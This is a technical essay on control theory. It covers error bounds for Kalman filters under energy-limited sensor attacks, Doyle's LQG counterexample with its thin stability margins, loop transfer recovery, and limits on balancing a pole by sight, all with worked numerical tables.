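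In *Discrete-Time Kalman Filter Error Bounds in the Presence of Misspecified Measurements*, Teichner and Meir (2023) study a filter with the wrong measurement equation. They similarly reduce a high-dimensional adversarial problem to a convex problem in one unknown, and they obtain bounds for both finite and infinite horizons.

Choosing L is easier than choosing δ, because AR is a convex function of L. Zhang and colleagues draw random states and noise, solve the attacker's problem for each draw, and adjust L by gradient steps, which converge to the best matrix. Minimising SR plus various multiples of AR traces the best possible trade-off between them.

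### What the attacker gains

Theorem 3.1 of the paper bounds the extra error from the attack:

AR − SR ≥ 2ε E‖Lᵀb‖ + ε² λmin(LᵀL)

AR − SR ≤ 2ε E‖Lᵀb‖ + ε² λmax(LᵀL).

Here λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues prove this with tools from convex optimisation, but it also follows from expanding the square:

‖b − Lδ‖² = ‖b‖² − 2 δᵀLᵀb + ‖Lδ‖².

The first term averages to SR. The second measures how far the attack can build on the existing error. It is at most 2ε‖Lᵀb‖, which the attacker reaches by pointing δ along −Lᵀb. The third is the error that the attack would cause by itself, and it is at most ε² λmax(LᵀL), or ε²σ₁². The upper bound adds the two maxima, although they usually need different perturbations. The lower bound follows from pointing δ along −Lᵀb and assuming the smallest possible third term, which is zero whenever there are more measurements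 than state variables, as there normally are.

The bounds differ only in their ε² terms, so they are nearly equal when the budget is small. If the state is a single number, the upper bound is exact and, as Zhang and colleagues note, agrees with the formula in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020).

In the one-variable example the exact formula becomes

AR = P + 2ε ‖L‖ √(2P/π) + ε² ‖L‖²,

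where P is the nominal error. The squared length ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared weights, 0.411 for the Kalman filter, and this is also its sensitivity S(K) in the 2020 theorem. The two agree because independent noise of variance R in each measurement adds R‖L‖² to the error. For a linear filter, then, the same number limits the damage from random noise and from an attack.

| Gain K | Error without attack | Error with ε = 0.5 | Error with ε = 2 |
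|---|---|---|---|
| 0.597 (Kalman) | 0.597 | 1.10 | 3.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.627 | 1.06 | 3.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.962 | 1.30 | 2.77 |

The best constant gain is about 0.5 against the smaller budget, only slightly below the Kalman gain, and about 0.28 against the larger one. AR grows with both P and ‖L‖, and Kalman filters with an inflated R have the smallest ‖L‖ for a given P. So with one state variable, the best filter against this attacker comes from the same family as the robust filters of the 2020 theorem. This follows from the formula, though Zhang and colleagues don't draw the conclusion.

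### Why poor observability needs large weights

Suppose a camera measures only a car's position, and the estimator calculates the car's speed by dividing the change in position between two images by the time between them. If the images are 0.1 seconds apart, a 1 centimetre error in one position becomes an error of 10 centimetres per second in the speed. Speed has only a weak effect on the measurements, so the estimator has to magnify small differences between them, which also magnifies any error an attacker adds.

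The observability gramian puts a number on this:

W = Σ (Aᵗ)ᵀ CᵀC Aᵗ, summed from t = 0 to N.

For an initial state x, xᵀWx is the total energy of the measurements that x would produce without noise. If W has a small eigenvalue, the state can change a lot in some direction while the measurements barely change. With no noise, the largest magnification σ₁ of the least-squares estimator of the initial state is exactly 1/√λmin(W).

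With noise, the weights grow only up to a point. The next table gives the Kalman filter for each c in the one-variable system, where the sensor's output is cx plus noise of variance 1. The gramian is for a long horizon.

| c | Gramian | ‖L‖ | Error without attack | Extra error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
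| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.84 | 4.26 | 1.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 4.94 | 1.03 |

As the signal weakens, the filter at first magnifies it more. Eventually the measurements contain so little information that the filter starts to give them less weight. This also reduces the attacker's influence, but by then the estimate is poor even without an attack.

Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 put the gramian into bounds on AR − SR for the Kalman estimator. In the simplified versions, A shrinks all states by a factor ρ and may rotate them, and each kind of noise is equally strong in every direction. Let σ₀², σ_w² and σ_v² be the variances of the initial state, the process noise and the sensor noise. Let V be, roughly, the variance of each state variable before any measurement, and let σ_max² and σ_min² be the larger and smaller of σ₀² and σ_w². Theorem 3.2 is

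AR − SR ≥ 2√(2/π) (ε/√n) σ_v ‖C‖² [ V / ( (N+1) σ_max² ‖W‖ + σ_v² ) ]².

The norms here are the square roots of the sums of squared entries. With C fixed, the bound rises when ‖W‖ falls, which requires all the eigenvalues of W to be small. For Theorem 3.3, put q = σ_min² √λmin(W). Then

AR − SR ≤ (εV/q) [ 2√n √(σ_max² + σ_v²/q²) + ε/q ].

This bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue, so it grows if the sensor measures the state poorly in even one direction. Neither bound estimates the extra error closely. For the one-variable example with six measurements, an initial variance of 1 and ε = 0.5, the Kalman filter's true extra error is about 0.5. Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound of 0.02, and a sharper version of Theorem 3.3, described below, gives an upper bound of 2.

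Theorem 3.3 also seems to be wrong as printed, because it fails in a simple case. Suppose the state follows a random walk, x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), with σ₀ = σ_w = 1 and an almost noiseless sensor, and the first state is estimated from six measurements. The Kalman smoother's estimate nearly equals the first measurement, so an attacker with ε = 2 can apply the whole perturbation to that measurement and add 4 to the squared error. The theorem's upper bound is 2.3. The gramian weights all six measurements equally as evidence about the first state, although process noise makes the later ones much less informative, and the proof relies on an inequality that doesn't account for this. Theorem 3.1 and the argument about magnification don't depend on that inequality.

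### More sensor noise and a lower bound

Theorem 3.3 has a sharper version for the case where

√λmin(W) ≥ σ_v / σ_min²,

that is, where the sensor sees every direction of the state well compared with its noise. It replaces 1/q with q/(q² + σ_v²), which falls as σ_v rises. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more sensor noise can lower the upper bound. (Their remark on this leaves out the square root in the condition, but the theorem includes it.) The Kalman gain is lower for a noisier sensor, so the filter magnifies the attack less.

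A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower extra error. Exact values are available for the one-variable system, again with the Kalman filter recomputed for each R. The condition holds in every row if the horizon is long.

| Sensor noise R | Error without attack | Extra error, ε = 0.5 | Extra error, ε = 2 | Total error, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.476 | 3.99 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.498 | 3.22 | 3.82 |
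| 4 | 1.39 | 0.449 | 2.35 | 3.73 |

With ε = 0.5, raising R from 0.25 to 1 lowers the upper bound on the extra error from about 2.5 to 2.2, while the true extra error rises slightly. An upper bound only guarantees that the extra error stays below some level. To show that one system has more extra error than another, Zhang and colleagues would need a lower bound for the first that exceeds the upper bound for the second, and their lower and upper bounds are much too far apart for that.

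More surprisingly, the last column shows that the system with the worst sensor has the smallest total error against the larger budget. As in the fog example, the better sensor does worse only because its filter has a higher gain. With R = 0.25 and a gain of 0.347, the attacked error is only 2.58.

### The experiments on linear systems

The first experiment uses a two-dimensional state that rotates by a fixed angle at each step, and the sensor reads only the first coordinate. The matrix A has α on its diagonal and ±β off it, with α² + β² = 1. For α = 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, the state turns by about 18, 11 and 8 degrees per step. When the state turns more slowly, the second coordinate takes longer to affect the sensor's readings.

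Zhang and colleagues give the smallest eigenvalues of the gramian as 1.22, 0.81 and 0.58. These are the square roots of the correct values for six measurements, 1.49, 0.66 and 0.34, so the order is unaffected. With a budget of 0.5, both SR and AR rose as α approached 1, and the two ends of the trade-off curve moved further apart.

This agrees with the magnification explanation but doesn't support Theorem 3.2. Slower rotation moves observability from one direction to another without reducing the total, since the two eigenvalues always add up to 6. The norm ‖W‖ therefore rises from 4.75 to 5.67 as α goes from 0.95 to 0.99. The lower bound falls slightly, even though the measured trade-off gets worse.

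A second experiment resembles the car-speed example. The state is a position and a velocity, the sensor measures the position, and the time step ρ varies from 0.1 to about 3.2. The attacker's energy is 0.25, less than half of the 0.6 that random noise contributes on average over the six measurements. When the time step was short and observability low, the robust smoother had a much smaller adversarial risk than the Kalman smoother. This advantage shrank as observability improved, so a designer gains little from defending against this attacker when the state is well observed.

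### A small neural network

All the bounds assume a linear estimator, and a nonlinear one might escape the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two layers of ten neurons to estimate the initial position and velocity from the six measurements, for several measurement matrices C. The network's trade-off curves were roughly the same as those of the best linear estimator.

The method for finding the worst perturbation needs a fixed matrix L, so it can't compute the network's adversarial risk (AR) exactly. The risk was instead estimated with 100 steps of projected gradient ascent. Each step changes the measurements slightly in the direction that increases the error, while keeping the perturbation within the budget. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so the plotted AR is only a lower bound on the network's true risk.

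This error favors the network, so it strengthens their conclusion. The network appears to do about as well as the linear estimator under an attack that may be too weak, and it can only do the same or worse against the true worst case. But testing one small network doesn't rule out a better nonlinear estimator. For Gaussian noise without an attacker, no estimator, linear or nonlinear, has a lower mean squared error than the Kalman filter. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result that linear estimators are optimal in the purely worst-case problem. Neither result establishes whether a linear estimator is optimal for the mixture of random noise and attack that they study.

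The network received six numbers generated by a linear system, so the test says nothing directly about a network that reads images.

### H-infinity and mixed filters

Control engineers had methods for worst-case disturbances long before machine learning researchers began studying adversarial attacks. An H-infinity filter minimises the largest possible ratio between the energy of the estimation error and the energy of the disturbances. It assumes nothing about which disturbances are likely, so it often loses a lot of accuracy in ordinary conditions. A mixed filter minimises mean squared error, as the Kalman filter does, while keeping the worst-case ratio below a chosen limit. It treats random and worst-case disturbances separately, whereas the definition of adversarial risk assumes an attacker who can react to the noise that occurred.

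Zhang and colleagues compared the three approaches and the ordinary Kalman filter on a stable system with two state variables and one sensor. Their adversarially robust filter used a horizon of 10 and a budget of 0.75. With random noise only, the Kalman filter did best. They then added a slow sensor drift, a sine wave with height 1 and a period of ten steps. The adversarially robust filter did much better than the Kalman and H-infinity filters and slightly better than the mixed one. The H-infinity filter was too conservative in both tests.

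Over ten steps, the drift has an energy of 5, about nine times the budget of 0.75² = 0.56 that the robust filter was designed for. But a smooth sine wave is not the worst perturbation of that energy, so the test shows that the filter also helps with an ordinary fault. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the mixed filter's limit to 1.7 for good performance under this drift, which makes the comparison fair. They see the robust filter's main advantage as its single setting, ε, which directly represents the size of the disturbance. The result still comes from one system and one form of drift.

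*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) uses H-infinity methods to study a stronger attacker, who can replace the measurements entirely and only has to avoid triggering an alarm. For a Kalman filter on one stable system with two state variables, the paper bounds the largest error at any moment at 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack.

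They then choose the gain by minimising the worst-case ratio without an attack plus β times the ratio with one. On 100 random stable systems, a larger β lowered the error bound under attack but usually raised the bound for normal operation, so the designer again has to trade accuracy against robustness.

### Longer horizons and other attackers

The experiments with a budget use short horizons, and the system has no controller, so an attack can corrupt the estimate but can't move the machine. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits. Its case with feedback includes a pole balanced by sight. In estimation, the attacker has unlimited total energy but limited average power, knows only past and present noise, and can also disturb the state itself.

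If the attack enters only through the state, the robust filter is a Kalman filter that assumes a larger error covariance. With one state variable, its gain is therefore higher than the nominal filter's, as it would be if the filter were designed for stronger wind.

Zhang and colleagues' theorems bound the damage to an undefended estimator, whereas Lee and colleagues measure how much nominal accuracy the robust filter loses. In a test with a = 0.9 and a varying measurement strength c, this loss grew as c became small. Their lower bound stayed close to the true loss, but their upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. For systems with several state variables, the lower bound becomes negative, and therefore useless, when the attacker is weak.

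Limiting the attacker's energy also excludes some plausible attacks. Mo and Murray (2015), in *Multi-dimensional state estimation in adversarial environment*, consider an attacker who can set up to l of the sensors to any value. If removing some set of 2l sensors makes the state unobservable, the worst-case error is infinite for every estimator. Poor observability also makes attacks with a limited energy budget more damaging.

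*Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) studies image attacks that make an object detector misclassify objects. The detector then supplies measurements only intermittently, which can make an ordinary Kalman filter unstable. A small error added to each measurement is a poor model of these attacks, because they remove measurements altogether.

*A robust approach to sigma point Kalman filtering* (2025) extends robust filtering to nonlinear systems. It tests robust and standard filters under the least favourable model within a set tolerance of the nominal one. The robust filters had smaller errors in every case, and in a variant of the test the standard filters lost track of the state completely. The robust filters were designed for these conditions, so they were likely to do better.

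Other designs replace part of the Kalman filter with a network. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes KalmanNet, in which a recurrent network (one with an internal memory) computes the gain at each step and the filter otherwise predicts and corrects as usual. The designer trains the network on the error of the state estimate. Since the gain depends on earlier estimates, an attacker who changes the measurements can also change the gain. Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply because the gain is no longer a fixed matrix L.

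*Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports that a related filter stayed nearly as accurate as the optimal Kalman filter when the measurement noise in the test differed from that in training. The filter's uncertainty estimates did not always match its actual errors. The test changed the noise but had no attacker, so it measures the kind of robustness in the 2020 theorem, not the filter's adversarial risk.

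## An optimal regulator with almost no stability margin

A wrong scale factor in the measurements can make a stable linear loop unstable, whereas rain, fog or an attacker with limited energy cannot. In the example below, the designer chooses the weights of an optimal regulator, and a factor m multiplies the strength of the feedback. Robustness here is how far m can move from 1 before the loop becomes unstable.

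The regulator is of the LQG type, which combines a Kalman filter with the linear feedback law that minimises an expected quadratic cost. If the controller could measure the whole state exactly, that feedback law would be very robust. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, the loop would stay stable if its gain fell by up to half or rose without limit. It would also have a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, so it could tolerate a lag of a sixth of a cycle at the frequency where the loop gain is 1. The Kalman filter has matching properties. Because both parts were robust, control engineers hoped for many years that someone would prove a similar guarantee for the combination.

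Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with a counterexample. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none."

### Doyle's plant

The controlled system, or plant, has two state variables and runs in continuous time, so the equations give rates of change:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v.

The sensor measures only x₁. The same disturbance w, of intensity σ, enters both equations, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. (Intensity is the continuous-time counterpart of variance.) The regulator minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer assumes m = 1 in both the feedback law and the filter's model.

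The solution is unusually tidy. The feedback law is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the innovation, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The plant and the filter together have four state variables, so the stability of the loop depends on the four roots of a polynomial:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4) s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6) s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df] s + [1 + (1 − m)df].

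The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. Only the last two contain m, and they give Doyle's two conditions:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

Expanding the polynomial from the equations above gives the same two terms as the paper. With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and the conditions require m to lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary, as Doyle says, but not quite sufficient. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, which also checks a combination of all the coefficients, raises the lower limit to 0.93. The upper limit stays at 1.01, so an actuator that responds 2 per cent more strongly than the designer assumed makes this optimal loop unstable.

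If the whole state were measured and f were still 10, the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2, so the small stability margin comes from adding the filter.

Larger gains reduce the margin further, because the upper limit is 1 + 1/(df). Doyle points out that engineers had often lowered the weight on control effort or assumed more driving noise in the hope of a better design, and here both changes shrink the margin. Choosing the weights cautiously doesn't help much either, because f and d are always above 4, which keeps the upper limit below 1.0625.

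### Why one per cent is enough

The upper limit is easiest to understand with the plant at rest away from its target, at x₁ = 1. It stays there only if x₂ stays at −1, which requires the push m u to be exactly 1. Given a constant reading of 1, the regulator settles on a command of df/(1 + df), or 100/101 with the gains above. At m = 1 the push is therefore about 1 per cent too weak, so x₂ falls a little further and x₁ drifts back towards zero. Raising m to 1.01 removes this shortfall and holds the plant where it is, and any larger m drives it away from the target.

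The drift is slow at first. If time is in seconds, a displacement doubles about every 16 seconds at m = 1.02 and about every 4 seconds at m = 1.1. A short test might miss the drift at m = 1.02.

A camera with a scale error has the same effect. Suppose the actuator is perfect but the perceived position is 1.01 times the true one. The regulator then receives a reading of 1.01 when the plant is at 1, and its command rises from 100/101 to exactly 1. The actual push is the same as with a correct camera and m = 1.01. More generally, a signal in a loop with one input and one output passes through the actuator, plant, sensor and regulator in turn, and a constant factor anywhere along the way multiplies the strength of the whole loop. A reading of (1 + ε)x₁ therefore gives the same polynomial as m = 1 + ε. (With several sensors this no longer holds in general, because a scale error in one of them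 leaves the other readings unchanged.)

A perception map's average error gives almost no information about this fault. If the position stays within 30 centimetres of the target, a scale error of 2 per cent changes the reading by at most 6 millimetres, which the map's other errors could easily mask. Stability depends on how much the reading changes when the position changes, and that can be wrong even when the map is very accurate on average.

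Training can produce a scale error. When an image leaves the position uncertain, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is, on average, closer than the true position to the mean position in the training data. If the ideal predictor leaves 2 per cent of the variance in position unexplained, its readings rise by only 0.98 on average for each unit of true position. Doyle's loop could remain stable with that predictor, but not with one that left 8 per cent unexplained, whose readings would rise by only 0.92 on average.

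### Other plants with thin margins

Doyle's plant is artificial and unstable, and the disturbance enters it in a peculiar way, so ordinary systems might not have the same problem. Doyle says that stable counterexamples are easy to construct, although the paper doesn't give one.

Bernhardsson and Åström take a more realistic example from a textbook by Anderson and Moore, and conclude from it that "even the masters can make a bad design with LQG." The example is an aircraft in gusty wind, with two measured accelerations and one control input. The textbook's second design puts more weight on damping a slow vibration, at about 1.5 radians per second, and greatly reduces it, but a 5 per cent change in the plant's gain makes the loop unstable.

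Digital controllers, which act at discrete time steps, can have the same problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of Doyle's example in which the gain factor has to stay between 0.9802 and 1.0007 and the phase margin is 0.07 degrees. A reinforcement learning program, which learns a controller by trial and error, arrives at the same fragile regulator if it fully minimises the same cost function on the same plant.

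### Loop transfer recovery

Doyle ended the 1978 paper by suggesting that a designer might regain robustness by giving up some of the filter's accuracy, and that adding fictitious noise to the design calculation looked like a promising way to do it. In *Robustness with observers*, Doyle and Stein (1979) turned this suggestion into a procedure now known as loop transfer recovery.

Doyle worked on it in a Honeywell research programme for the US Navy that began in 1974 and aimed to make optimal control useful to practising engineers. *Optimal Linear Control*, the programme's final report (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), says the programme initially assumed it would be enough to study the case in which the controller can measure the complete state. Doyle's counterexample shows why studying only that case was not enough.

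The procedure leaves the feedback law alone and changes only the filter. When computing the filter gain, the designer replaces the process noise covariance Q with

Q + η B Bᵀ,

where B is the matrix through which the command enters and η is a number the designer chooses. The added noise doesn't exist. As η grows, the filter gain rises and the margins approach those of a loop with the whole state measured.

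The equation for the estimation error explains the choice of B. The command drops out of that equation only if it has the same effect on the plant and the model. If the real effect is m times the assumed one, the difference (m − 1)Bu remains as a disturbance in the direction B. A filter designed for large random disturbances in that direction corrects the resulting errors quickly, whatever their cause.

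The direction of the added disturbance matters as much as its amount. In Doyle's plant with f = d = 10, adding 10,000 to σ, the disturbance that enters both equations, raises d to 102 and lowers the upper limit on m from 1.01 to 1.001. Adding 10,000 at the plant's input instead raises the limit to 1.55.

### Doyle and Stein's example

Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce the data for the 1979 paper's example. The plant has the transfer function (s + 2)/((s + 1)(s + 3)), so it is stable without a controller. Its process noise is strong and enters both state variables in a fixed ratio of −61 to 35. The margins, errors and costs in the table are calculated directly from these data. The error is the sum of the two variances under the true noise, and the last column gives the quadratic cost relative to that of the optimal LQG regulator.

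| Regulator | Phase margin | Estimation error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state measured | 86° | 0 | 0.57 |
| Kalman filter, η = 0 | 15° | 371 | 1 |
| η = 1,000 | 42° | 943 | 1.38 |
| η = 10,000 | 74° | 1,457 | 1.68 |

The optimal filter reduces the phase margin from 86 degrees to 15, even though the plant is not obviously difficult to control. With η = 1,000, the margin almost triples, while the estimation error rises by a factor of 2.5 and the cost by 38 per cent. Bernhardsson and Åström describe this setting as better robustness at low extra cost. That seems fair for a loop that previously had a margin of only 15 degrees, but the estimate is much worse. Harvey and colleagues likewise describe η as trading the accuracy of the state estimate for stability margin.

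### When recovery works

Full recovery requires the plant to have as many measurements as commands and to be minimum phase, meaning its transfer function has no zeros in the right half of the complex plane. A plant with one such zero first responds in the wrong direction. For example, when a car reverses around a bend, its front end first swings out the other way. Bernhardsson and Åström compare recovery to reconstructing the state with an inverse of the plant, and that inverse is unstable if the plant has a zero in the right half-plane.

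Even where full recovery is possible, designers usually stop at partial recovery because of noise. Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications*, note that a fully recovered loop would have an infinite gain margin, which no real system can maintain. At high frequencies, Doyle's plant weakens signals in proportion to the square of their frequency, whereas the loop with the whole state measured weakens them only in proportion to the frequency itself. To make up the difference, the regulator has to amplify fast changes in the measurement, and in a camera's output most of these are noise. Mahinzaeim and Mehran add that partial recovery reduces performance somewhat at low frequencies, where feedback is most useful.

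A digital controller may not be able to recover the margins fully, as *Closed-Loop Control of a Piezo-Fluidic Amplifier* (2020) points out, but partial recovery can be enough in practice. The paper uses the method on a fast air valve. It raises the assumed ratio of process noise to sensor noise until the loop behaves much as it would with the whole state measured, and settles on a ratio of 10. This gives a phase margin of 80 degrees and room for the gain to rise about ninefold.

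### The opposite change to the filter

Loop transfer recovery and the robust filters of the 2020 theorem both start from the Kalman filter and give up nominal accuracy, but they move the gain in opposite directions. The 2020 filters are designed for a noisier sensor and so rely on it less, while recovery designs the filter for a noisier plant, which makes it rely on the sensor more.

Doyle's plant has no zeros, so it meets the conditions for recovery. Applying recovery to it shows the effect on a camera-driven loop. The feedback gain f stays at 10 and the true σ at 60. The two filter gains are the corrections to x̂₁ and x̂₂ per unit of innovation.

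| η | Filter gains | Stable range of m | Estimation error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 30 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 13, 44 | 0.56 to 1.24 | 188 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 18, 117 | 0.41 to 1.55 | 631 | 442 |

In the last row, the loop stays stable when the camera overstates the position by half, but its estimate is 21 times worse in nominal conditions and more than 20 times as sensitive to sensor noise. If rain doubled the measurement noise, the error would rise by 19 with the original filter and by 442 with the repaired one.

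The 2020 recipe of assuming a larger R has the reverse problem. It lowers both filter gains and brings the sensitivity down from 19 towards 12, the lowest value possible for this unstable plant. But d stays above 4, so with f = 10 the upper limit on m stays below 1.025. Even with the filter adjusted for rain, a camera that overstates the position by 3 per cent could still destabilize the plant.

The one-variable system from earlier, with a = 0.9 and true values Q = R = 1, shows the same reversal with less arithmetic. If the designer assumes Q = 10, the extra noise is the same kind of fictitious noise that recovery adds, because the command enters the only state variable.

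| Assumed Q | Gain K | Error | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.411 |
| 10 | 0.915 | 0.849 | 0.842 |

The second filter is 42 per cent less accurate and twice as sensitive to sensor noise. This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, by which any filter less sensitive than the Kalman filter must be less accurate. A less accurate filter need not be less sensitive, because raising the gain above the Kalman gain worsens both accuracy and sensitivity.

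In return, the share of a prediction error that remains after the correction step falls from 40 per cent to less than 9 per cent. If gusts raise the true Q to 5, the second filter's error is 0.88, compared with 1.34 for the Kalman filter.

However, a higher gain doesn't always widen the stability margin. Suppose the controller in the one-variable system applies u = −0.9 x̂, which would bring the state to zero in one step if there were no noise. The loop is then stable for m up to 3.5 with the Kalman gain, but only up to 2.3 with K = 0.915. Recovery moves the margins towards those of the loop with the whole state measured exactly, which are narrower in this discrete-time example, with a limit of 2.1. This loop already had a wide margin with the Kalman gain, and raising the gain would reduce both its accuracy and the range of m for which it is stable.

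Giving up accuracy thus improves robustness only if the gain moves in the right direction for the fault that occurs. The physical source of the fault doesn't determine that direction. Rain on the lens and a wrongly assumed camera height are both measurement faults, but rain calls for a filter that follows the camera less. In Doyle's plant, the wrong height acts as a model error, so the filter should follow the camera more closely.

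## Balancing a pole by sight

In the attacks on the Kalman filter, no controller acted on the corrupted estimate. The usual test case with a controller is a pole balanced on a cart, where the pole falls over if the controller does nothing. The studies below vary the height of the point on the pole that the camera observes, and the strength of attack that the controller is designed for. They perturb the loop with sensor noise, or with an attack on the state, the measurements or the force on the cart. They measure how strongly the loop amplifies noise, or the loop's average control cost.

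### Why it is harder to look lower on the pole

In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) analyse a person balancing a pole on one hand. They model the hand as a cart on a straight track and the pole as a weight at height ℓ above the cart. For a uniform pole, ℓ is two thirds of the pole's length. The eye measures the horizontal position of a single point on the pole, at height ℓ₀.

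If the hand does nothing, the tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt), where

p = √[ (1 + μ) g / ℓ ],

g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the mass of the pole divided by that of the cart. With ℓ = 1 metre, a pole of 0.1 kilograms and an arm of 3.25 kilograms, p is 3.18 per second, so a small tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds. A shorter pole falls faster, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom. The weight of the pole matters much less. Leong and Doyle give the example of a 20-kilogram gym bar, which is tiring to hold but about as easy to balance as a light pole.

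The height of the watched point matters because some movements of the pole leave that point where it is. Suppose the hand moves so that the point at height ℓ₀ stays exactly still. The pole then turns about that point, and the weight above it topples as if it stood on a pole of length ℓ − ℓ₀, at the rate

q = √[ g / (ℓ − ℓ₀) ].

The eye cannot see this motion, which does not occur when the person watches the weight itself. As the watched point moves down, q falls from infinity towards p, and the hidden motion becomes more like the pole's ordinary fall. In the example, the two motions coincide when the watched point is at a height of 3 centimetres, the common centre of mass of arm and pole. A falling pole pushes the arm back just far enough to keep that point still, so a person who could see only that point could not tell that the pole was falling.

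### A limit that holds for every controller

Leong and Doyle turn this into a lower bound on noise amplification. Let T be the factor by which the loop multiplies sensor noise of a given frequency to produce movement of the watched point. For a reaction delay of τ seconds and a watched point below the weight, the largest value of T over all frequencies is at least

e^(τp) · (q + p) / |q − p|.

In the proof, T is a function of a complex frequency s, and its size at s = iω is the amplification of noise with frequency ω. In any stable loop, T equals 1 at s = p, because a measurement error that grows at the rate p is indistinguishable from a fall, and the controller has to respond to it in full. T also equals 0 at s = q, where the motion is hidden, and contains the factor e^(−τs) for the delay. Dividing T by e^(−τs)(s − q)/(s + q) removes the zero and the delay but leaves its size unchanged at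 every real frequency. At s = p, the quotient's size equals the bound. The quotient has no singularities in the right half-plane, so by the maximum modulus principle its size at p cannot exceed its largest size on the imaginary axis, which is the worst amplification.

The table applies the formula to the one-metre example with a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle consider typical of human vision.

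| Height of the watched point | Rate q of the hidden motion | Worst amplification is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | none | 2.6 |
| 0.9 m | 9.9 per second | 5.1 |
| 0.5 m | 4.4 per second | 16 |
| 0.2 m | 3.5 per second | 54 |

Watching a low point on a long pole is worse than having a short pole. A person who watches the weight on a 25-centimetre pole faces a bound of 6.7, but watching the 25-centimetre mark on a one-metre pole raises the bound to 40. (The caption to one of Leong and Doyle's plots reverses the effect of the watched point, but their text and formula agree with the table.) Leong and Doyle say readers can check these predictions at home with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks peripheral vision.

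The bound does not depend on the controller. It sets a minimum for the average of log T over all frequencies, with most weight on the low ones, so better tuning can only move amplification from some frequencies to others. Leong and Doyle use this to explain why the pole sways more, at one or two cycles per second, as the task gets harder.

A more accurate camera reduces the noise that enters the loop but does not change how much the loop amplifies it. According to the bound, watching the weight instead of the half-way mark helps as much as cutting the noise to a sixth. A faster camera also helps. With the 57-millisecond delay of the Honda Accord's vision system, the value in the first row of the table would be 1.2 instead of 2.6. The designer can also measure a second point on the pole, which reveals the tilt and removes the hidden motion. The cap is meant to prevent the person from doing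 this.

### An attacker inside the loop

The bound describes the worst frequency of sensor noise. Lee and colleagues instead ask how much ordinary performance a controller loses when its designer prepares for an attack. Their attacker can add a signal δ to the state, the measurements or both in the linear model. As in their estimation problem, the attacker doesn't know the future noise, and the average energy of δ per step can't exceed a budget ε.

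The loop's performance measure is a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared command, averaged over a long run. The nominal cost is this average with random noise alone, and the LQG regulator minimises it. The adversarial cost is the average with the same noise plus the worst attack within the budget. With an attack but no noise, the problem becomes the H-infinity problem.

To find the best controller, they first replace the limit on the attacker's energy with a penalty. The attacker may use any amount of energy but incurs a penalty of γ² per unit, so a high γ means a weak attack. They solve this easier problem and then search for the γ at which the attacker's best strategy uses exactly ε units of energy.

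The one-variable system shows how the solution works when the controller can measure the state exactly. Add a command and an attack to it, and take x² + u² as the cost:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t) + w(t) + δ(t).

Let G x² be the future cost of starting from x without noise, less what the attacker pays. The best command is u = −L x, where

G = 1 + 0.81 G⁺ / (1 + G⁺), G⁺ = G / (1 − G/γ²), L = 0.9 G⁺ / (1 + G⁺).

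Without an attacker, G⁺ equals G, and the first equation becomes G² − 0.81 G − 1 = 0. The Kalman filter's prediction variance solved the same equation, so G is again 1.484, and L is 0.538. An attacker makes G⁺ larger than G, so the controller penalizes deviations of the state more heavily and corrects them more strongly.

In the worst attack, the attacker takes the value that the state is about to have at each step and adds a fixed fraction of it, G/(γ² − G). For γ² = 4 this fraction is 0.66, so the attacker pushes the state 66 per cent further in the direction it was already going. When γ² is 1.81 or less, the attack is penalized so lightly that no controller can keep the cost finite.

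| Price γ² | Feedback gain L | Nominal cost | Excess over the best nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.538 | 1.4839 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.550 | 1.4843 | 0.0004 |
| 16 | 0.562 | 1.4856 | 0.0017 |
| 8 | 0.589 | 1.4911 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 1.5186 | 0.0347 |

The drop in accuracy in the last row corresponds to a budget of ε = 0.52, about half the variance of the random noise. An attack of that strength raises the nominal controller's loss from 1.48 to 4.87, and the robust controller reduces it only to 4.71. In this easily controlled system, robustness sacrifices little accuracy but also doesn't help much.

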